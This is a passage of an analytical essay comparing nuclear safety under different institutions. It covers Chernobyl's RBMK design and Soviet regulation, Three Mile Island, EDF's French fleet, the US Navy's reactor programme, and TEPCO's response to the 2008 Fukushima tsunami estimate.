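The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name concealed its main work, making nuclear weapons, controlled the design of Soviet reactors. Its design bureau, NIKIET, designed the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which had led the research for the Soviet atomic bomb, was responsible for the reactor's physics. The Ministry of Power ran Chernobyl and most other Soviet nuclear power stations.

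The fullest account of how these bodies worked together is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. It reprints the 1991 report of a Soviet commission led by the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg. According to the commission, planners in the 1960s compared three reactors for Chernobyl and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds. The two ministries chose a gas-cooled reactor in 1968, then switched to the RBMK the next year because its equipment was easier to obtain.

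Until 1984 the nuclear inspectorate was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, and it then still belonged to the authorities that built power stations and generated electricity. Soviet rules required designers to list every way a reactor departed from the safety regulations and to get the inspectorate's permission. The safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors listed none, and the inspectorate approved it in 1975. Shteynberg's commission later found that the design broke nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations. This was hardly regulatory capture, because the inspectorate had never been separate from the industry.

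Nobody outside the industry could stop it either. The Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, approved the design, and the Communist Party's Central Committee had helped to confirm the site. No private insurer had to price the risk, and no court could overturn the licence. Inside the industry, nobody was responsible for a power station as a whole. The commission complained that the ministries made the important decisions, that each organisation was responsible only for its own part of the work, and that some bodies that had made crucial decisions no longer existed.

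### Why the RBMK could run out of control

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which releases heat and more neutrons. Neutrons split further atoms more easily if something slows them down. In most reactors the cooling water does this, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In the RBMK, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons, and the water mainly affects them by absorbing some. When the water turns to steam it absorbs fewer, so the chain reaction speeds up, which produces more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, because the steam bubbles are called voids.

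Reactor physicists measure changes in the strength of a chain reaction in units of β, the share of neutrons (less than 1 per cent) that appear after a delay of seconds. A disturbance smaller than one β raises the power slowly enough for control rods to counteract it, but above one β the power can multiply within about a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that a complete loss of cooling water would at first strengthen the chain reaction by two β, then weaken it until the reactor shut itself down. Calculations in the 1980s showed that the loss would strengthen the reaction by five β.

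The void coefficient depended on the state of the fuel. A new RBMK had about 200 extra absorbers in its core and a slightly negative coefficient. As the fuel burned, operators removed the absorbers to get more energy from it. Measurements at the Leningrad station, which began in 1973, showed the void effect rising from −0.2 β to about +5 β. Chernobyl's fourth reactor had only one extra absorber left by April 1986.

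The second fault was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the reaction when they enter the core. About 4.5 metres of graphite, often called the rod's tip, hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When the rod was fully withdrawn, this graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of its channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power in the bottom of the core rose before the absorber arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

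If most rods were already partway into the core, this hardly mattered. NIKIET calculated after the accident that with the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core, an emergency shutdown weakened the reaction strongly. With 15, the minimum that the operating rules allowed, it weakened the reaction by less than one β in the first six seconds. With seven, it strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds. The operators had no gauge for this number, and a computer 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. Their rules described it as a help in spreading the power evenly through the core and didn't mention that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

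### Warnings before 1986

In November 1975 a fuel channel burst in the first RBMK, at Leningrad, and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, but a commission of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building knew this was wrong. In May 1976 the commission recommended urgent work on the emergency shutdown system. The Kurchatov Institute wanted a faster one, but nobody had built it by 1986. The operators of other RBMK stations did not learn the real cause of the accident.

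In late 1983, engineers starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's fourth, measured the effect of the control rods. That December, the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power could strengthen the chain reaction, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The engineers proposed a new rod design and, until it was ready, a limit on the number of rods operators could withdraw completely.

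NIKIET wrote to all RBMK stations in February 1984 that it intended to impose such a limit, but the limit never entered the operating rules, and nobody explained the danger to the operators. The proposed limit might not have helped much anyway, because, according to Shteynberg's commission, a crew could have obeyed it with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core.

### The night of the accident

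Chernobyl's engineers wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could briefly keep the cooling pumps running. They should have tested this before the fourth reactor entered service in December 1983. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, a test in 1985 failed because the turbine's power ran down too quickly.

On the afternoon of 25 April the grid controller in Kiev asked the station to keep generating, so the reactor ran at half power for another nine hours. Soon after midnight its power fell almost to zero, for reasons that investigators have not established. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons and builds up after a reduction in power, kept the power low. The operators withdrew almost all the control rods and raised the reactor's output to 200 megawatts of heat, about 6 per cent of full power. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts,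 but they went ahead with the test.

The test began at 1:23:04, and for half a minute nothing alarming happened. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and nobody knows why. The equivalent of about eight control rods was in the core at the time. As the rods came down, the power surged in the bottom of the core, the fuel there broke up, and the water flashed to steam. The excessive-power alarms went off three seconds after the operator pressed the button. Within ten seconds fuel channels were bursting. The space around the core could withstand the rupture of two channels, and when more than two burst, the pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover and tore open the remaining channels.

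### Two reports on the causes

In August 1986 Soviet scientists led by Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute presented their account of the accident to experts in Vienna. They blamed an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the operators and did not mention the effect of the control rods. INSAG found this explanation plausible and worked with the Soviet experts to write its first report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1. But it warned that a report prepared so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

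Western analysts then found it hard to reproduce the power surge in computer simulations using the Soviet data, so they looked for a further cause and suggested the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987, and the group revised its findings in 1992.

| What the operators did | INSAG-1, 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
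| Left too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, but they did not know that it made the emergency shutdown dangerous |
| Ran all eight cooling pumps | Unsatisfactory | No rule forbade it, though some pumps exceeded their flow limits |
| Disconnected the emergency cooling system | A violation | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown that followed the loss of both turbines | Removed a safeguard that would have saved the reactor | The rules allowed it, and that shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |

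The group still considered the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one planned. But it now gave more weight to the design, the weak inspectorate and a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. By safety culture it meant the habit, from ministers down to operators, of putting safety first. Psychologists who had studied the staff at Chernobyl found them no better or worse than those at other Soviet stations, which also suggests that the accident could have happened elsewhere.

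Some of the causes remain in dispute. NIKIET's 1990 calculations confirmed that the falling rods shifted the power to the bottom of the core, but by these calculations the surge was too small to destroy the fuel without some other disturbance, such as failing pumps. NIKIET had designed the rods and so had an interest in that conclusion. The models were also crude, and small changes in the starting data altered the results considerably. INSAG thought the exact cause did not matter much, because any of several weaknesses could have destroyed the reactor. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, rejected part of INSAG's revised report. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the group was repeating a mistake about the cooling water that he had pointed out in 1987.

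A Soviet court convicted six Chernobyl employees, including Dyatlov, but no designer went to prison. According to Schmid's *Producing Power*, the employees defended themselves by pointing to the reactor's design.

### How many people died

Two workers died in the explosion or within hours of it, and 28 people, mostly firefighters and station staff, died of acute radiation sickness over the following months. By 2005 doctors had found almost 7,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people who had been children or teenagers in the affected regions in 1986. Radioactive iodine in milk caused many of these cancers. Thyroid cancer is usually curable, and 15 of the patients had died by 2005.

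Estimates of the total number of deaths depend on the assumed risk from very small doses. The usual assumption is that the lifetime risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by about five percentage points per sievert. If 500 million Europeans each received half a millisievert, about as much as they get from natural sources in ten weeks, this would mean 12,500 deaths. No study could detect these among the roughly 100 million of the same people who will die of cancer anyway.

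The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of the three most affected countries, estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Also in 2006, Greenpeace estimated 93,000. A 2009 book by Alexey Yablokov and colleagues claimed 985,000 deaths by 2004, but it attributed general increases in mortality to radiation, and few specialists accept it. Almost all of these deaths are external harm, which the station's owner had no financial reason to prevent.

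### Monopoly, secrecy and production targets

Monopoly explains part of what went wrong at Chernobyl. The Ministry of Power had no other supplier of reactors, and a few organisations employed nearly all the experts. The Kurchatov Institute was responsible for the RBMK's physics and then helped to determine why the reactor had exploded. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led the institute's research on the safety of these reactors, told its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the design was to blame. Volkov later wrote to the country's leaders. In June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of an official council that blamed the accident on the operators' mistakes.

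Independent experts would have found it easier to contradict him. But having a choice of designs did not protect Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had a second main type of reactor, the VVER, which planners considered for the station before choosing the RBMK. The Ministry of Power was also separate from the organisation that designed the reactors, yet Volkov criticised the ministry for running unstable reactors for years without demanding a proper investigation.

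Secrecy kept the causes of the Leningrad accident from the people who most needed to know them. Military habits also shaped the designers' thinking. One of them wrote in 1990 that years of running military reactors without accidents had taught them to rely on correct instructions, and that Chernobyl had shown this to be a mistake. But secrecy can't explain why the designers did nothing about the rods, since they had known of the problem for more than two years. Secrecy did its clearest harm after the explosion. The government announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout, and many children went on drinking contaminated milk.

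Production targets affected the design as well as the operators. NIKIET argued in its documents for the control system that a sudden, complete shutdown was unacceptable in normal service because the stations supplied so much of the electricity on their local grids. The system therefore reduced the power in a controlled way after most faults. Station staff had more to gain from meeting the plan than from stopping a reactor. Such pressures also arise outside state enterprises, as the neglect at the Millstone plant in Connecticut showed.

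### Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is a useful comparison with Chernobyl because a private utility ran the plant under an independent regulator, and four American companies competed to sell reactors. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The instruments seemed to show that the system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

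The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake, but at low power and with little damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident. As with the RBMK's control rods, the manufacturer knew of a danger and the operators did not. Competition between manufacturers did not prevent this, and may have made it worse, since a company with rivals has a reason to keep quiet about faults in its products.

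Far less radioactivity escaped at Three Mile Island than at Chernobyl, because a strong containment building enclosed the reactor. People living nearby received a smaller dose on average than they would from a chest X-ray. Chernobyl's reactor had no such building, though Shteynberg's commission thought there was too little research to say whether one would have held. The Three Mile Island reactor also shut down within seconds and then melted slowly from the heat left in its fuel, whereas the chain reaction at Chernobyl grew out of control.

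A presidential commission published its findings on Three Mile Island seven months after the accident, criticising the manufacturer, the utility and the regulator as well as the operators. The American industry then changed its training and began to share its experience systematically. According to INSAG-7, the Soviet industry did neither, although the accident was known worldwide.

### The inspectorate, the Party and Loviisa

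The lack of an independent regulator explains more of the accident than the other causes do, because the RBMK broke rules that the Soviet Union had already written. An inspectorate with the power to refuse a licence could have prevented the accident without predicting it, by enforcing the requirement that an emergency shutdown stop the chain reaction quickly. The European Nuclear Society says that the RBMK would not have received a licence elsewhere. The society represents people with an interest in treating Chernobyl as a purely Soviet failure, but the fact that the reactor broke nine articles of the Soviet rules supports its claim.

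Finland's regulator required more of Soviet-designed reactors than the Soviet regulator did. The two reactors at Loviisa, which started up in 1977 and 1980, are VVERs, a Soviet design in which boiling water weakens the chain reaction. The Finnish authorities based their requirements largely on American ones, so the owner, Imatran Voima, put the reactors inside steel containments of an American type, which the standard Soviet model lacked, and fitted German control equipment. When the steel of the reactor vessels grew brittle faster than expected, the owner replaced the outermost fuel with steel dummies to protect the vessels.

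Imatran Voima was a state enterprise, so state ownership by itself did not prevent careful engineering. But Loviisa differs from Chernobyl in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the regulator. Finland had a free press and an elected government, and it could have bought its reactors elsewhere; its other nuclear company bought from Sweden. Soviet designers had to satisfy the Finns in a way they never had to satisfy the Ministry of Power.

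Loviisa's accident-free record is by itself only weak evidence that the plant is safe. Its reactors have run for about 95 reactor-years in total, and the RBMKs had run for somewhat less than 100 when Chernobyl exploded. If Loviisa's true risk were one disaster per 100 reactor-years, it would still have had about a 38 per cent chance of running this long without one. The containment and the other changes that the Finns required are better evidence.

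One-party rule made each of the other problems worse, since newspapers could not report the Leningrad accident and no opposition could ask about it. Yet the Soviet Union and its allies also ran VVERs under weak inspectorates without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The VVERs did have serious accidents, including a fire in 1975 that disabled most of the cooling pumps of one at Greifswald in East Germany. With so few reactors, luck may have played a part, but the VVER's design was also more forgiving of mistakes than the RBMK's.

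The Soviet authorities also showed that they could fix the RBMK once they wanted to. Less than seven weeks after the explosion, they announced measures that included more absorbers and a higher minimum number of rods in the core. Over the next few years they replaced the rods, cut the time for full insertion from 18 to 12 seconds, and added a separate emergency system that works in 2.5 seconds. They made these changes before the country had an effective independent regulator, and without pressure from any competitor. Seven RBMKs were still running in Russia at the end of 2025.

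## Électricité de France and the US Navy's reactors: single operators with few accidents

Électricité de France (EDF) runs all of France's nuclear power stations, and none of its present reactors has had a core melt. The US Navy reports no reactor accident in more than 7,500 reactor-years. Both are state monopolies, as the Soviet industry was, and they are the best evidence for having a single operator run reactors.

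### A standard fleet

EDF ordered 34 reactors of 900 megawatts, then 20 of 1,300 and four of 1,450. All are pressurised-water reactors, in which the cooling water also slows the neutrons, and those within each series are close copies of one another. EDF closed the two oldest in 2020 and started up a newer model, Flamanville 3, in 2024, so it now has 57.

In a fleet of similar reactors, a lesson from one usually applies to many others. In 1991, during a pressure test at the Bugey plant near Lyon, engineers found a leak from a cracked tube in the lid of a reactor vessel. EDF found similar cracks at other reactors and replaced lids across the fleet over the following years. Many American reactors had tubes of the same alloy, and their owners knew of the French discovery, but most kept their original lids. Acid leaking through a crack of this kind caused the corrosion found in the lid at Davis-Besse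 in 2002. American utilities share their experience through a common institute, but each decided for itself whether to pay for a new lid.

Standard designs also save the regulator work, because it reviews a whole series at once before checking each reactor. The Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) was the regulator until the end of 2024, when the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ASNR) replaced it. According to ASNR (2026), in July 2025 it settled the conditions for running all 20 of the 1,300-megawatt reactors up to the age of 50, before the first of them began its ten-yearly shutdown.

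### The French record

Libmann (2000), in *Safety of French reactors in service*, counted 800 reactor-years without a significant release of radioactivity. Roughly 1,500 more have passed since without a core melt. By the rule of three, 2,300 reactor-years without a serious accident are compatible with a true rate of up to one per 770 reactor-years, or one every 13 or 14 years for 57 reactors.

Libmann's total fits only the pressurised-water reactors. EDF's earlier reactors, which used gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons, did worse. In October 1969 a refuelling error at Saint-Laurent, on the Loire, cut off the cooling gas to some of the fuel, and about 50 kilograms of uranium melted. In March 1980 a metal plate came loose in the second reactor there and blocked several cooling channels, and about 20 kilograms melted. Both accidents are rated level 4 on the seven-level International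 Nuclear Event Scale, on which Three Mile Island is a 5 and Chernobyl a 7.

EDF ran six of these gas-cooled reactors for a total of about 120 reactor-years, so it had one partial melt per 60 reactor-years. At that rate, its later fleet would have had almost 40 partial melts. EDF was a state monopoly throughout, so the improvement must have come from something other than market concentration, such as the change of design, better instruments or experience.

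No event at the pressurised-water reactors has reached level 4. At the lower levels, events with the same rating can be very different. The Laka Foundation's *Europe*, a list kept by a group critical of nuclear power, includes two level 2 events from 2017 that each concerned 20 reactors. In one, an earthquake could have disabled equipment that the emergency diesel generators needed. The two level 2 events that ASN reported for 2024 each involved one contaminated worker, but a count of rated events gives all four the same weight.

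Incident counts also depend on what plant managers report. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, in *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, studied the local commissions of elected officials and other residents that monitor French plants. The commissions can investigate problems and inform the public but cannot give orders to a plant. An earlier version of the study combined plants' incident reports from 2008 to 2015 with the commissions' annual budgets. More local monitoring made plants comply better with the reporting rules but had little or no direct effect on safety.

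The same economists examined more than 13,000 small incidents between 1997 and 2015 in *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?* They found that safety improves in a reactor's early years and later declines. In a 2017 version, each extra year of age raised the expected number of automatic shutdowns at the 900-megawatt reactors by 15 per cent in 1997, but by only 6 per cent in 2014. If the increase stayed at 6 per cent a year, a reactor would still have almost 80 per cent more expected shutdowns after ten years. EDF built its reactors quickly, so many are ageing at the same time, and 25 had passed 40 years by January 2026.

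### Brittle steel and falsified records

Reactors built to a standard design also share faults. In 2014, tests found too much carbon in the steel of the lid and bottom of the reactor vessel for Flamanville 3. Excess carbon makes steel brittle, so cracks spread more easily. The parts came from the Creusot forge in Burgundy, which belonged to Areva, a reactor manufacturer that the state also controlled.

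ASN told Areva and EDF to look for the same fault elsewhere. ASN's *Additional inspections required on steam generators of five EDF reactors* reports that EDF found carbon-rich steel in the steam generators of 18 working reactors. The parts in 12 of them came from a Japanese forge and might contain particularly high carbon concentrations, so buying from a second supplier had not protected EDF. In October 2016, when inspections were finished or under way at seven of the 12, ASN ordered EDF to shut down the other five within three months and inspect them.

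In January 2017, with a cold spell coming, EDF asked to postpone one of the inspections, at Tricastin in the Rhône valley, by two weeks because of the risk to the grid. The regulator, ASN, agreed, judging the delay acceptable for safety, according to its *Carbon concentration anomaly in the steel*. A two-week delay is little evidence that EDF had captured the regulator, but EDF's request would have been weaker if another company could have supplied the power. By late February all 12 reactors had permission to run.

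The inquiry into the steel also uncovered false paperwork. Prompted by ASN, Areva reviewed the forge's records, but only back to 2010. ASN (2016) rejected this as superficial and told the company to go back to at least 2004. In April 2016 Areva reported irregularities in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts made since 1965, about 50 of which seemed to be in French power stations. Test results were missing, altered or inconsistent. De Clercq of Reuters reported that Areva admitted possible falsification and began to review 6,000 files, and that the Paris prosecutor opened an investigation. French and foreign regulators said the irregularities posed no safety risk.

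The Fessenheim 2 reactor stayed shut from June 2016 until 2018 because of doubts about a steam generator. The wider review found 601 departures from requirements in the files of just 12 reactors, according to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017). Many were presumably minor, since the review also counted breaches of the forge's internal rules. ASN made each reactor's restart depend on its analysis of that reactor's files.

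Areva's own checks, EDF's supervision of its supplier and ASN's inspections had all missed the irregularities for decades. They came to light because ASN refused to accept the first review. At the end of 2017 EDF bought most of Areva's reactor business, including the forge, so it now owns the supplier it has to supervise. ASN let EDF start Flamanville 3 with the original lid on condition that EDF replace the lid later. According to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026), the reactor was to shut for almost a year from 26 September 2026, partly for the lid replacement.

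### The cracks of 2021

EDF itself found the next shared fault late in 2021, during the ten-yearly inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor in western France. There were cracks near welds in the pipes that inject cooling water into the reactor in an emergency. The cause was stress corrosion, in which corrosion opens cracks in metal under tension. The pipes were made of a stainless steel that engineers had considered resistant to it.

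EDF shut all four of its 1,450-megawatt reactors, then found similar cracks at Penly, a 1,300-megawatt plant. ASN wrote that EDF decided to shut about 15 reactors or keep them shut, and that the 16 most susceptible reactors were all from the newest series. The shape of the pipes was one of the main causes. The older reactors have different pipework and were less vulnerable, so France benefited from not having a completely uniform fleet.

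Up to 32 of the 56 reactors then in service were idle at once. According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*, nuclear output fell to 279 terawatt-hours, down 81.7 (23 per cent) from 2021. France became a net importer of electricity for the first time since 1980. World Nuclear News reported in *EDF posts record loss in France due to reactor outages* (2023) that EDF lost 17.9 billion euros, largely because of the shutdowns. Besides the cracks, the shutdowns were due to a major overhaul EDF had already planned and maintenance it had put off during the pandemic.

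Suppose a country has 50 reactors, and each design has a one in ten chance of a hidden fault that would stop every reactor built to it. With a single design, the chance that all 50 stop is 10 per cent. With five designs of ten reactors each, the chance of at least one such fault is 41 per cent, but the chance that all 50 stop is one in 100,000. On average, five reactors stop in either case. Standardisation leaves fewer faults to find, but a single fault can stop far more reactors.

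That damage would be a risk of power shortages if the regulator is willing to stop every faulty reactor, or a risk of an accident if it hesitates. ASN had called since 2013 for enough spare capacity to cope with such a fault. In 2022 it did not have to order the shutdowns, because EDF stopped the reactors on its own initiative during a European energy crisis, when electricity was exceptionally expensive. This is good evidence that a sole supplier can put safety before output, but it doesn't show what the regulator would have done if EDF had refused.

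By early 2026 EDF had found more than 80 significant cracks, some of which cast doubt on the strength of the pipes. ASNR considers the situation under control, because EDF knows which pipes are susceptible and can detect cracks and replace damaged sections. Révolution Énergétique's *Nucléaire : la corrosion sous contrainte n'est plus un problème selon l'ASNR* reports a new crack, in October 2025, in a section EDF had replaced only four years earlier. ASNR's chairman now describes stress corrosion as part of the life of the plants.

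### A state owner and a merged regulator

The French state owned about 84 per cent of EDF in 2022, then bought the remaining shares for nearly 10 billion euros and became the sole owner in June 2023. The purchase probably changed the company's incentives very little, since private shareholders had never controlled it. A state owner can absorb the cost of a long shutdown, which helps safety. But the government now bears the whole loss when the regulator stops a reactor, and the president appoints the regulator's chairman, though only after parliamentary committees give their opinion.

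The regulator changed more. Until 2025 the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), with about 1,600 people, carried out research and technical assessments, and ASN, with about 500 officials, made the decisions. Anyone could see when ASN departed from IRSN's advice. An Act of May 2024 merged the two into ASNR. According to ASN, the government wanted to keep safety standards high and keep pace with the planned construction of new reactors.

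Lorino, in *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*, asks whether the reform is a democratic step backwards that puts cost and speed ahead of safety. Parliament required internal rules to separate expert assessment from decisions, but the staff responsible for each now answer to the same commission. The merged body does have all its expertise in house, which is an advantage because a regulator facing a single large operator needs a great deal of it. That expertise may soon shrink, because the state plans to cut the body's operating and investment funds by a quarter over three years and take the savings from research, according to its chairman's statement to parliament, reported in Public Sénat's *Sûreté nucléaire : en pleine réorganisation, l'ASNR alerte sur son manque de moyens*.

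ASNR judged that EDF operated its plants satisfactorily in 2025, with fewer cases of reactors running outside their limits. One year is too short to reveal any effect of the merger, and ASNR has an interest in the reform's success.

### The Navy's reactor office

The US Navy has about as many reactors, on submarines and aircraft carriers, as the country's commercial utilities do. An office called Naval Reactors, which belongs jointly to the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for every Navy reactor from design to disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover built up the office from the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. The director now serves an eight-year term by law, much longer than most naval postings, and so is likely to face the consequences of their own decisions.

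The Bettis and Knolls laboratories design the reactors for the office. Its representatives at the shipyards report directly to headquarters, which can stop work that does not meet its standards. New operators spend about six months in the classroom and another six on a working training reactor. Once a crew is at sea, examiners regularly come aboard to inspect records and run emergency drills, and a poor result can end a captain's career.

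On the published record, the Navy's programme has run for 7,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a true rate of up to one accident per 2,500 reactor-years. American commercial reactors of the usual water-cooled types have had one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have had a 22 per cent chance of having no accidents, so the difference could easily be luck. Naval reactors are also much smaller than commercial ones and spend much of their time at low power or shut down in port.

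### What made the programme work

Rickover chose his officers himself, interviewing thousands of candidates. He also insisted that each piece of work have a named person responsible for it, so that nobody could shift the blame to a committee. In the Soviet nuclear industry, by contrast, no one was responsible for a power station as a whole.

The Navy's selection and training were not enough on their own to prevent accidents. All four operators in the control room at Three Mile Island had served in the Navy's nuclear programme. They cut back the emergency water partly because they had been trained to keep one of the reactor's tanks from filling completely. That priority made sense on a small naval reactor but was wrong for a large commercial one that was losing its coolant. The operators also no longer had the Navy's inspections and engineering support.

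The Navy sells no electricity, so it loses no revenue when it shuts down a reactor. But fleet commanders want their ships at sea, which creates a different pressure to keep reactors running. Naval Reactors can resist this pressure because the office does not command the ships and its director is a full admiral. It therefore has some of the independence of an outside regulator, although it also designs and buys the reactors.

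Other military reactors had no customers either, and some of them had fatal accidents. In January 1961 a worker at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, pulled a control rod too far out during maintenance, and the resulting explosion killed all three men present. That July a cooling pipe failed on the Soviet submarine K-19, which had no backup cooling system, and eight men who improvised one died within weeks. In 1985 an explosion during the refuelling of another Soviet submarine, at Chazhma Bay near Vladivostok, killed ten people. The Soviet navy was as much a monopoly as the American one, and the two were racing each other to build submarines.

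### What outsiders cannot check

The phrase "no reactor accident" leaves out some disasters at sea. The submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. Navy investigators thought that a burst seawater pipe had probably damaged electrical equipment and caused the reactor to shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to climb. The reactor worked as designed, so the loss isn't counted as a reactor accident, but Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster. A second nuclear submarine, Scorpion, sank in 1968 with 99 people on board, for reasons still in dispute.

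The NRC does not license naval reactors, and the Navy keeps their designs and most incident reports secret. It publishes yearly figures on workers' radiation doses and on radioactivity in harbours, which would make a large release hard to hide. But there is no public count of accident precursors like the one for commercial reactors, so outsiders can't tell how close the programme has come to one.

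Some lapses have become public. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's cooling water for about a month and forged the records, and it removed the captain. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating in exams at a reactor training site in South Carolina. The Navy discovered and punished both frauds, which counts in the programme's favour, but outsiders can't know how many similar cases it missed or kept secret. Congress's auditors examined the programme's laboratories and training reactors in 1991 and judged their safety practices adequate.

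## Regional utility monopolies: TEPCO at Fukushima Daiichi and Pacific Gas and Electric in California

The Soviet Union and France each had one operator of nuclear power stations, so nobody could compare either operator with another under the same rules. Japan and California have several private utilities, each with a regional monopoly. In both places, one company had disasters that ruined whole towns, while a neighbouring utility with the same regulator and a similar hazard did much better.

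### How Japan's utilities earned their money

Japan divided its electricity supply among regional companies in 1951. There were ten of them, nine with reactors, according to Eco-Business' *Japanese nuclear plant survived tsunami, offers clues*. The largest was Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which sold about a third of the country's electricity. Large customers could change supplier from 2000, but few did, and households could not switch until 2016.

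The government approved household prices that covered a utility's costs plus a return on its assets, about 3 per cent by 2008. Under this formula, a new sea wall costing 8 billion yen would eventually have earned TEPCO some 240 million yen a year on top of its cost, so price regulation gave the company little reason to refuse one. But an idle reactor cost TEPCO money, because the company had to burn more oil and gas and could not pass on the extra expense until the next price review. In July 2007 an earthquake shut all seven reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and the company made its first annual loss in 28 years.

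### Falsified records

TEPCO had a history of hiding faults that might force it to stop its reactors. In August 2002 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then the regulator, announced 29 cases since the late 1980s in which the company seemed to have falsified inspection records. Some concerned cracks in the steel shroud around a reactor's core. An engineer who had inspected the reactors for General Electric had alerted the government in 2000. Officials took two years to publish the case, and meanwhile gave his name to TEPCO. The company's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 TEPCO had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

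In 2007 TEPCO also admitted that in 1978 control rods had slipped out of a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi and that a chain reaction had run for more than seven hours without anyone reporting it. Other utilities made admissions too. Tohoku Electric, the monopoly for north-eastern Japan, had concealed an emergency shutdown at its Onagawa plant in 1998, so a spotless reporting culture cannot explain Onagawa's safety in 2011.

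### The estimate of 15.7 metres

Fukushima Daiichi stood on the Pacific coast, 10 metres above the sea. When TEPCO applied to build it in the 1960s, the company assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of an earlier one from Chile. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), the company raised the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres in 2002, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and moved some pumps higher.

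That method assumed that no large tsunami would originate off the coast of Fukushima. But in July 2002 the government's earthquake research body said that a magnitude 8 earthquake of the kind that causes tsunamis could happen anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan. It put the chance of one within 30 years at 20 per cent for the whole trench and about 6 per cent for any one stretch.

*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026), which draws on evidence from the criminal trial, gives the fullest account of TEPCO's response to this warning. In 2006 the government told utilities to recheck their plants against new earthquake rules. TEPCO's civil engineers decided that they had to use the 2002 warning, and in the spring of 2008 a subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The engineers began to plan a sea wall and an offshore breakwater. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto,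 the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided instead to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question and to keep the old design height until the study was finished.

Makoto Takao, who managed the engineers, testified that he "lost heart". A subordinate expected the society to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, because no technical material contradicted the warning. Takao's predecessor as group manager regarded the decision as buying time. In 2009 the engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan countermeasures, but the company rejected this proposal too. Chiba reports in *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant* that an internal paper from 2008 had called such measures "indispensable".

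TEPCO says the figure came from a rough trial. Nobody had a model of an earthquake off Fukushima, so the calculation used one from an 1896 earthquake further north. *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports a spokesman's statement that the trial assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of the source. The company also looked for sand left by a great tsunami in 869 and found none in the south of the prefecture. These doubts are fair, but a doubtful estimate can still justify a precaution. If TEPCO had given the warning only a one in ten chance of being right, the chance of the flood in 30 years would still have been 0.6 per cent. The government estimates that the accident has cost about 23 trillion yen, so the expected loss would have been about 140 billion yen. *TEPCO found wanting after knowing full well the tsunami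 danger*, in the Asahi Shimbun, reports that the company had priced a tide barrier at 8 billion yen. An offshore breakwater would have cost tens of billions.

TEPCO's shareholders could lose no more than the company's net assets, about 2.5 trillion yen, and any further damage would fall on others. At the same odds, the shareholders' expected loss was 15 billion yen, enough to justify the cost of the barrier but not of the breakwater.

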